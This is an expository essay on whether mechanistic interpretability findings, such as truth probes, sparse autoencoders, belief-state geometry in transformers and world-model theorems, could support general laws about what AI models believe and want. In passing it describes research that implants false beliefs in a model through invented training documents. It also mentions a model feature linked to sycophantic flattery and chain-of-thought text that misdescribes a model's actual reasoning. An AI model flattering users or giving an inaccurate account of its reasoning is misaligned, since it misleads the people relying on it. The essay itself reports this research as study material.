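# Whether interpretability findings support general laws about what AI models believe and want

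## What a law about a model's beliefs would have to say

Interpretability researchers try to explain what trained neural networks do and why, in terms people can understand. Those in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the explanation in the numbers a network computes between input and output. They have found internal structures that correspond to recognisable things, such as a landmark, a grammatical role or the pieces on a game board, and some of these structures also appear in separately trained networks.

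People explain one another mostly by beliefs and goals, and the philosopher David Chalmers expects the same to hold for AI. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that safety work depends on knowing what a system takes to be true and what it is aiming at. This raises the question of whether findings about internal structure can support general statements of the form "a model in this internal state believes p" or "has goal g". A developer who had such a statement could establish it on some models and rely on it in the next, instead of starting again with every new model.

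### From a sentence to a reading

A researcher might examine a language model's internals to find out whether the model treats the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" as true.

Most current language models are transformers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a long series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, reworks each token's list separately. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "Paris is the capital of", the token "France" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

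The numbers a network computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the running list at each token position is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum. If h₀ is the starting list, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add, then after layer n (leaving out a rescaling step)

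h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

Because the model adds its components' contributions together, a researcher can ask how large each one is. By the middle layers, the residual stream at the word "France" holds what the earlier layers have computed about the sentence so far, spread over thousands of numbers.

Interpreting those numbers requires the notion of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction w in the space of activations, so that the product w · h measures how strongly the property is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some researchers use "feature" for the thing inside the model and others for the property it stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In the Paris example, the vehicle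 is a direction and the supposed content is truth, and most of the dispute is over whether the direction really has that content.

The usual way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The researcher collects many true and false sentences ("Paris is the capital of France", "Rome is the capital of Spain"), runs each through the model, and records the activation at the last token in one layer. The probe is then trained to predict the true and false labels from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein give a toy example in which each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. On a plot, the true sentences lie towards one end of an arrow, the truth direction, and the false ones towards the other. They add that the arrow might mark some other difference between the two sets of sentences.

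A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them. For the Paris sentence, an SAE might return features for Paris, France and capital cities.

Probes and SAEs show what information an activation carries, but they do not by themselves show that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues warn in several forms. Researchers test for use with interventions, in which they change an activation and observe the output. Steering is an intervention that adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. If steering the Paris sentence towards "false" leads the model to plan a visit to the French government in some other city, then the direction affects the model's output. A fuller account would give the circuit, the subset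 of components and connections that carries out the computation. This might include attention heads that bring "Paris" and "capital" together at the last token, MLPs that supply the stored fact, and other components that compare the two and write the result along the truth direction.

### What the attribution of a belief adds

Beliefs and goals are both attitudes to propositions, and Chalmers uses an example to show why a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify either. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition wouldn't settle the attitude, since representing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. Similarly, if an SAE shows active features for Paris, France and capital cities, that doesn't establish whether the model is affirming that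 Paris is the capital of France, denying it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because he holds it even when he is asleep. In a network, dispositional beliefs would lie in the weights, the numbers fixed by training, and occurrent judgements in the activations. A probe of the activations therefore detects at most a judgement the model makes while processing the sentence. A law about dispositional beliefs has to be conditional, describing the state a model *would* enter if someone gave it the sentence. None of this requires the model to be conscious, since Chalmers uses a generalised notion of attitudes under which even a thermostat has simple ones.

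Philosophers disagree about what makes it correct to attribute a belief or desire to a system. Representationalists pick a candidate internal state, list the functions that beliefs perform, and check whether the state performs them. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes this approach in order to criticise it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for the candidate state: accuracy (it tends to match the facts), coherence (it treats related sentences consistently), uniformity (it works across subject matters) and use (the model draws on it in producing output). Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This formulation, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes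 from earlier philosophical work, doesn't mention internal states.

Saying that a model believes something implies more than that it answers a question correctly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on invented documents to implant false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, held to it when challenged, and represented it the way it represented true statements. The tests did not always agree. A model that had absorbed the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A law about models' beliefs may therefore have to specify how strongly a model believes something, or in what context.

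### Strict laws, hedged laws and single cases

Philosophers long took laws of nature to be statements that are true everywhere and imply what would happen in cases that never arise. Newton's second law is the standard example. A strict law, as the term is used here, has no exceptions and uses only the terms of one closed theory. Most sciences have few strict laws. Instead they have ceteris paribus (Latin for "other things being equal") generalisations, which hold under normal conditions and support predictions and explanations, but sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives "the lack of vitamin C causes scurvy" and the law of demand as typical examples.

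The best-known case in psychology links beliefs and goals to action. If someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain act is the best way to get it, that person will attempt the act. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (its abstract, at least, is a model of brevity) runs through the ways this can fail:

 the person may expect the act to bring something much worse, may feel incapable of it, may get distracted, or may suffer a brain haemorrhage. As *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* has it, no one can say precisely where the list ends.

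A description of one case applies only to that case. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. The finding that a probe on layer 15 separates true from false sentences about capitals could be correct for one instance but give us no information about another that differs only in its seed, the random starting point of training. Trott thinks interpretability researchers mostly want to generalise but have not settled which population of models they are generalising about.

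With that in place, the candidate law can be written out:

> For every model m in class C, and every occasion t on which conditions K hold, m is in internal state M at t if and only if m believes p at t.

In symbols, ∀m ∈ C, ∀t: K(m, t) → (M(m, t) ↔ B(m, p, t)). For goals, "has goal g" replaces "believes p".

The law would have to specify C, Trott's missing population, which could be all transformers, all models above a certain size, or nine seeds of one design. It would also have to define M by a procedure for finding it or by what it does. M cannot be a fixed list of coordinates, because nothing in the residual stream singles out particular axes, and the truth direction in one model may point anywhere in another. The "if and only if" makes two claims. The first is that M guarantees the belief, which a lie detector requires. The second is that the belief guarantees M, which is required to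 conclude from a negative reading that a model does *not* believe something. The second claim is much harder to support. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one direction that controls a model's refusals does not rule out other structures that also represent refusal.

K limits the conditions under which the law applies. A definite clause lists those conditions, such as plain English statements with no instruction to play a role and no steering. An indefinite clause excludes whatever might interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard dilemma for such generalisations. They are false without the clause, but an open-ended clause risks reducing them to "this holds except when it doesn't". If a probe misread the Paris sentence during a role-play, researchers could always excuse the error by calling role-play abnormal. To avoid that, they have to fix K before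 the test, without defining it by whether the probe's reading is correct.

### Three links, and how they come apart

For such a law to hold and be useful, three things must be true. The same mechanism must recur across the models in C (recurrence). It must correspond to the same belief or goal wherever it occurs (the bridge). And that belief or goal must predict behaviour in conditions that were not used to attribute it (prediction). Excellent evidence for one of these may not support the others.

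Trott has good evidence that one kind of attention head, which attends to the immediately preceding token, recurs across training runs. He studied nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. In nearly every run, these heads emerged after about a thousand training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The heads' positions in the network varied more. But attending to the previous token is not a belief, so finding these heads in more runs would not support a law about what models believe.

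Inferring a model's belief from a direction inside it can fail even when the direction seems to represent truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)* acknowledges that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

The Paris sentence can't be used to distinguish these, because it is true, familiar, plausible and endorsed by every expert. False claims that people in some past era believed are better test cases. In the same paper, a probe that separates what an era believed from what it rejected points in a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe. This is partly reassuring, because it means the two probes are not picking up the same signal. Friedman and Duede raise a subtler alternative, that a model might merely *accept* a proposition, treating it as settled for the task at hand, as people often do with things they do not believe. Acceptance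 shifts with the practical stakes and belief should not, but a probe trained on true and false sentences can't detect the difference.

There is also positive evidence for the bridge. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four tests and found strong accuracy in large models, reliable changes in behaviour under steering, moderate coherence, and truth directions that held across domains when the training data were diverse. These results make a good case for a belief-like state on a functional account of belief. They don't show whether the same circuit produces that state in each model, because a probe detects the result of a computation, not how the model reached it.

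Correctly reading a model's beliefs can also fail to predict what it does. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid, presented as text, to fetch a key and open a door. Before the model began to reason, probes could tell with 100% accuracy on unseen states whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Yet its moves often fell short of the best move given the decoded state, even on the 2,465 of 3,194 decisions where every probe was correct. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. Editing the activations gave only limited control over the move, while transplanting reasoning text from another decision redirected it. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because it depends on what the model is taken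 to want. The researchers inferred its preferences from its choices, and these predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from.

Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, predict models' answers without identifying a mechanism. They asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments). From some of the answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and stayed accurate for kinds of question and whole domains left out of the fitting. An interpretationist can say on this basis that the models have beliefs. But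 Smolin and Wilder did not examine activations, and two models could fit their account equally well without sharing any internal mechanism.

There are four positions on these links. The first, the universality hypothesis, is that training makes similar networks develop similar features and circuits, so a law could be based on what recurs across them. The second is that a state counts as a belief because of what it does in the system, so the link can hold across models whose mechanisms differ. The third, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, is that no strict law can connect the terms we use for mechanisms with the terms we use for beliefs, whatever features or circuits recur. The fourth is that behavioural evidence must come first, because only a model's behaviour across many settings can show which attitude, if any, an internal state amounts to.

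## The view that training forces models into shared structure

According to the universality hypothesis, the most optimistic of the four positions, training pushes every network towards internal arrangements that do well on its task. If only a few arrangements do well, separately trained networks should end up with the same ones.

### Curve detectors and clock arithmetic

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the hypothesis in *Zoom In* as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They had studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, almost neuron by neuron. Some neurons in its early layers respond to curves at a particular angle, as one might expect in a vision system. Others, called high-low frequency detectors, are less obvious. They respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps to locate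 the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in four differently designed networks, and saw a couple of such low-level features recur in networks trained on a different collection of photographs.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons transfer between models. They called their own evidence anecdotal, because two neurons can fire on the same images but represent different things. One might detect fur, for example, and the other dogs' bodies. For a convincing demonstration,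 they wrote, researchers would need to show that the same pattern of weights connects the matching features in each network.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, came close to meeting that standard on a very simple task. Their networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, which is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining any two gives an operation in the set. The paper also distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

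Addition on a clock face is an easy case to follow. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. A network can represent each number as a rotation, add two numbers by combining their rotations, and give each candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. The whole number k sets how far each hour turns the dial. Any k from 1 to 56 works, and a network can use several at once and add up the scores. For other groups, matrices take the place of rotations, and mathematicians have a finite list of the basic matrix systems, called irreducible representations, that could do the job.

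Chughtai and colleagues found that networks of different designs, trained on several groups, consistently used this method. In the network they examined most closely, which learned to combine reorderings of five objects, two of the six non-trivial matrix systems accounted for about 85% of the variation in the outputs. Keeping only those two components improved the network's predictions. But networks trained from different random seeds differed in which systems they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

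Weak universality would still allow a kind of law. A researcher could state that every network trained on a given group uses some selection from a known list of circuits, just as every substance contains some selection of the elements in the periodic table, and could use that law to make predictions about networks nobody has trained yet. But M, the internal state in the candidate law, would have to stand for a family of states, and someone would have to look inside each network to see which members it contains. The group example is also unusually easy, because mathematicians had completed the list long before anyone trained a network. Nobody has such a list for the ways a language model might represent that Paris is the capital of France.

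Researchers can measure how often features recur in real language models, but counting them cannot explain why certain structure *has* to be there. Two theoretical results offer a reason.

### What a good predictor has to keep track of

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory of optimal prediction from the physics of chaotic systems to predict the shape of a transformer's activations. They then trained transformers to test the prediction.

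They assume that a hidden process generates the training data. At each step the process is in one of several hidden states, emits a token, and moves to another state (or stays put). Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model. An observer sees only the tokens. Even an observer who knows all the rules must work out which state the process is in now, and the best available summary of the evidence is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this list a belief state and write it as η. When token x arrives, the observer should replace η with

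η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

T(x) is a table with a row and a column for every hidden state. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to a process that changes state as it emits.

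Their simplest example is the zero-one-random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its hidden states are S0 (about to emit the 0), S1 (about to emit the 1) and SR (about to emit the random digit). An observer who starts watching partway through should at first give each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is a 1. It can't have come from S0. It may have come from S1, which always emits a 1 and moves to SR, contributing 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to SR. Or it may have come from SR, which emits a 1 half the time and moves to S0, contributing 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to S0. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives (S0, S1, SR) = (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is a 0, it came either from S0, which moves to S1, or from SR, which moves to S0. Each possibility has weight 1/3, so the belief state becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

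| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Training rewards a transformer only for predicting the next token, but to predict well throughout a sequence, the network has to preserve every difference between past sequences that could affect later predictions. For example, the observer who has seen nothing and the one who has seen "1, 0" give the same odds for the next token. If that token is a 0, the observer who saw "1, 0" knows that a 1 must follow, while the other can give a 1 a probability of only 2/3. A network that had merged the two situations would therefore predict worse one step later.

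A theorem shows that a recurrent network, which carries a single running state from token to token, must hold all that information in its state to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues say that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and they treat it as a hypothesis. The theorem also leaves the format of the information open, so a network could hold the belief state in a scrambled form that no linear map could recover. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their test processes perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Linear representation in trained transformers is therefore a finding about training that has to be established by experiment.

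### A fractal in sixty-four dimensions

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, in which three hidden states produce three tokens. An ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state are three probabilities that sum to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points that the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Few people would guess that shape without the theory, which makes it a good test.

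Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 and never showed it the hidden states. Its residual stream held 64 numbers at each token position. They recorded the final-layer activations a for every possible input, then fitted a linear map, b ≈ Wa + c, from these activations to the belief states b that the theory assigns to those inputs. The map identified a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the activations closely reproduced the fractal when projected onto that plane.

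A regression on 64 numbers can sometimes produce an attractive pattern from very little, so the controls matter a lot. When the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the same fractal as the target but gave it the wrong labels, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually in training and became more exact as the transformer's predictions improved.

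These controls don't rule out the possibility that the fractal reflects only next-token predictions, because in Mess3 inputs that lead to different belief states also lead to different next-token predictions. The researchers tested this possibility with a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An observer of RRXOR can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next token. The researchers measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The transformer therefore represented information beyond what predicting the next token requires, as the theory had predicted.

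The RRXOR geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers together, not in the final layer or any other single layer. That makes sense, since the last layer has to produce only the next token and can drop distinctions that matter later. But it makes a general law harder to write, because a search for M in one chosen layer, which is how researchers usually train probes, would have missed a state that the transformer does represent.

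### The same geometry by different routes

All the results so far came from one kind of network. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the experiment with transformers and three types of recurrent network (LSTMs, GRUs and plain RNNs). A transformer's attention heads can use all the earlier tokens at once, whereas a recurrent network processes one token at a time and carries information about earlier tokens only in its running state.

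They also chose harder processes, which no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. A single quantum bit can generate the one they call the Bloch Walk. No finite quantum system can generate the Moon process, but a three-dimensional mathematical description of a more general type can. The networks are ordinary software and involve no quantum physics, so the question is only which compact description their activations match.

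Across Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process, and in every architecture, a linear map from the activations recovered the geometry of the most compact description of the process. For transformers and LSTMs, the researchers compared the angles between belief states in the activations with those the theory predicts, and found R² values of 0.99 to 1.00. An ordinary finite approximation to the same processes fitted much worse, with R² between 0.36 and 0.88. Networks with random weights also fitted badly under the same procedure, even though it used the joined activations of all the layers, so the large number of activations does not by itself explain the close fit in trained networks.

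At the level of what networks represent, then, these experiments support something close to strong universality. How the networks compute it is another matter. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined transformers with a single layer trained on processes of the Mess3 type. Bayes' rule works step by step, with each new belief state depending on the one before. Within a layer, attention can't do this, because it handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. What the attention heads compute instead is, to a close approximation,

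Pr(S) + Σ [Pr(S | zₛ) − Pr(S)],

where S is the current hidden state, zₛ is the token at position s, and the sum runs over every token so far. In words, the network starts from the average odds and adds, for each token separately, the amount by which that token alone would have shifted them. Older tokens count for less. In one of the transformers, the weight on a token shrank by a factor of about 0.55 with every further step back. The resulting sums form a fractal too, but the wrong one, and the MLP then turns it into the correct belief geometry.

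Shai and colleagues had left open whether transformers contain a circuit that performs the updates, and this answers much of that question. It also suggests that how widely a law could apply depends on what M includes. If M is the finished geometry, the class C of models that the law covers could include both transformers and recurrent networks. If M includes the steps that produce the geometry, C would include only networks with attention, because the intermediate fractal is a by-product of how attention works.

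### A search in a real language model

A process with three hidden states and three tokens is far simpler than English. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states for natural language, or even for a realistic board game, would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. A language model that represented them would have to compress them, and nobody knows what information it would keep. Nobody can calculate the ideal belief states for English either, so researchers can't compare them with a model's activations. Language models also predict imperfectly, whereas the theory describes perfect predictors.

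In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for such structures anyway, in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Levinson took an SAE with 16,384 features, grouped those that write to similar parts of the residual stream, and looked for groups whose combined activity fills a triangle or tetrahedron, as a mixture of three or four hidden states would. In an initial test on a small transformer trained on five known processes at once, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates, and random groupings of features produced three more, which served as controls.

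Levinson's main test was predictive. If a group of features encodes a mixture, the position inside the triangle should predict the next token better than any one feature in the group does. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test on at least one of two samples, and none of the controls did. In the causal test, Levinson pushed the activations towards one corner of the triangle and had another language model judge whether the text that followed matched a description of that corner. The candidates scored between 0.12 and 0.42 and the controls between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one candidate beat the best control, and it was also the only one to succeed in both tests. Only one did so partly because Levinson did not run the causal test on the other four groups that passed the predictive one, as their corners had no description clear enough to judge by.

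The surviving candidate seems to track grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third. But the judging model almost never recognised text from the second-person corner, and the predictive advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a genuine mixture ought to matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. It gives some reason to think that belief-like geometry exists in a model trained on ordinary text, but it comes from one layer of one model and is far weaker than the evidence from toy processes.

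### What a competent agent must know

The other theoretical argument is a proof about agents that pursue goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that this knowledge can be extracted from the agent's choices.

Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with a fixed probability. The agent is a deterministic rule that turns a goal and a history into an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals (go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher) or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal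 up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities.

The extraction procedure works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability P that pulling a lever opens a door. The agent's goal is to pull the lever ten times and have the door open either at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one of these outcomes at the start. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, and the chance of at most seven is about 62%. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more than r" for every r up to six and on "at most r" from seven upwards. The researcher sees the switch at seven and concludes that P is about 0.7. More pulls give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate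 less precise but still useful.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the estimated probability of an event whose true probability is 0.5 is within about 0.075 of the truth. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is about 0.015, so the agent could be unaware that the event is possible. A competent agent must therefore learn the common consequences of its actions but can miss the rare ones. The same paper proves that an agent that only has to reach goals on its next step need not learn any of these consequences.

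This is much closer to a strict law than anything in the belief-state experiments, because it covers every agent that meets the conditions, whatever its architecture and training, including agents that nobody has built. But the conditions are hard to meet. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the error. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate in the formula.

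*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always be at least half as good as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves that the agent need only be competent at much simpler goals, each a choice between two sequences, and that the error then falls faster as the goals get deeper.

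Cifuentes points out that when the theorem is extended to environments the agent cannot fully observe, it implies that a competent agent knows the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred to the agent's observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. The theorem doesn't hold for goals of that kind, which are more relevant to belief.

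In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring that an agent be competent on every goal. They prove that if a suboptimal agent's choices depend only on the current state and its goal, then for any permitted failure rate short of total failure, there is some depth at which the agent does worse. Researchers therefore can't count on improving the estimate indefinitely by giving such an agent deeper goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a single transition, its estimate of that transition must be accurate, with an error that scales as 1/n plus a term that depends on δ. In one comparison at depth 100, the new error bound was 0.67%, while the original was 5.31%.

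Issuing the certificate requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, from an outside source. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly, there is always a false model of the world under which the same behaviour looks competent. The agent's choices alone therefore can't show whether poor performance comes from a wrong picture of the world or from bad planning. Their experiments check the certificates but do not test whether training produces world models, because the researchers gave the agents an explicit model to plan with.

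None of this identifies an internal state. Richens and colleagues prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy, meaning its overall pattern of choices, but they are clear that their proof does not show whether the agent uses that model to plan. The activations must contain the information somewhere, because the network computes its choices from them. But two equally competent agents could store it in unrelated ways, so the theorem guarantees that they share knowledge but not a mechanism. In the candidate law, the theorem supports a claim about C but does not specify M.

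The procedure also recovers the truth about the environment, with an error that shrinks as the agent becomes more competent, whereas an agent's beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to recovering beliefs. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, the same procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove. Both versions also require the researcher to know which goal the agent is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique, infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a known world model. A researcher who knows neither the goal nor the model therefore can't use one method to supply what the other needs.

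### Whether a belief state is a belief

Shai and colleagues took the term "belief state" from the theory of prediction, where it carries no psychological commitments. But philosophers who think belief comes in degrees would recognise most of what it describes. An observer of the zero-one-random process who has seen "1, 0" gives a probability of 1/2 to a definite proposition, that the process is about to emit its fixed 0. The observer revises this probability as evidence comes in, and misleading evidence can make it too high or too low.

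It is less clear what these beliefs are about. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, so the data do not determine which hidden states are the real ones. Shai and colleagues use the smallest sufficient description, which distinguishes two states only if they have different implications for future tokens. Riechers and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "belief states" are not always probability distributions over hidden variables, although they always correspond to a probability distribution over future tokens. The theory therefore guarantees only that the beliefs are about the sequence, and anything about the world behind it is an interpretation that researchers add.

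This matters for a language model because people write the sequences it predicts, and people are sometimes wrong. Shai and colleagues note that an ideal predictor has to infer from the context which of many users it is dealing with and what state that user is in. To predict a writer who thinks Rome is the capital of Spain, it has to track that belief, and to predict an encyclopaedia, it has to track that the capital is Madrid. An ideal predictor would represent both, perhaps side by side and in the same format, and nothing in the theory of prediction identifies either as what the model itself holds true.

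Suppose the optimists are right that every large language model develops the same geometry of belief states. Researchers could then find a well-defined state M in each new model. They would still have to decide whether being in M amounts to believing that p or to expecting a writer who believes that p. If the two states differ at all, they differ in how the rest of the model uses them.

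## The view that beliefs are identified by what an internal state does

Representationalists hold that a system believes that p if it has an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role, meaning that it has the right causes and effects. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace the position to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a stricter version, on which an explicit representation of p is enough by itself. Because this version omits the causal role, it would count a model as believing whatever it represents a mistaken writer as believing.

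Different mechanisms can play the same role. Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if physically different systems can be in it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that anyone who thinks people and language models both have degrees of belief must accept this, since people have neurons and models run on chips. The same goes for two models. One might mark a sentence as true along a single direction in layer 15 and another might spread the mark over several layers, yet both could believe that Paris is the capital of France. The candidate law would then describe M by its role:

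> Under conditions K, model m believes p at time t if and only if some state of m at t carries the information that p and plays role R.

This view leaves R unspecified, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows that the choice of R can affect whether a system counts as having beliefs. If R consists only of dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways, language agents, which combine a language model with a memory of stored sentences, can have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists take R from an empirical theory of human cognition, and may deny that language agents have beliefs because these systems are built so differently from people.

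### What a thought log would record

Chalmers's research programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He takes the task from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes and desires. Nobody knows a person's brain that well, but researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network, so the task is more realistic for AI.

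The long-term goal is thought logging, in which a second system would take these facts as input and list the AI's attitudes as they change. Chalmers's sample log for a chess player records the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One solution is to log only occurrent attitudes, not dispositional ones.

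Chalmers judges existing methods by two principles about what gives a state its content. On the information principle, a neuron represents edges if its firing correlates with edges under the relevant conditions. On the use principle, a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Many theorists combine the two, because information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy than for perception, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

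Causal tracing identifies beliefs almost entirely by what internal states do. Researchers corrupt a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it stops answering "Paris", then restore them piece by piece to find which ones bring the answer back. They can then edit the layer that matters most so that the model places the tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time.

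Probes rely on the information an internal state carries, and a researcher must already know which propositions are true to train one. Sparse autoencoders don't require this, but they mostly find concepts, and it isn't clear that they can find attitudes. Chalmers cites a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. A model can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may reflect a habit rather than a thought. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, comes in whole sentences and may state goals, but it often misdescribes the process behind the answer and leaves out much of it.

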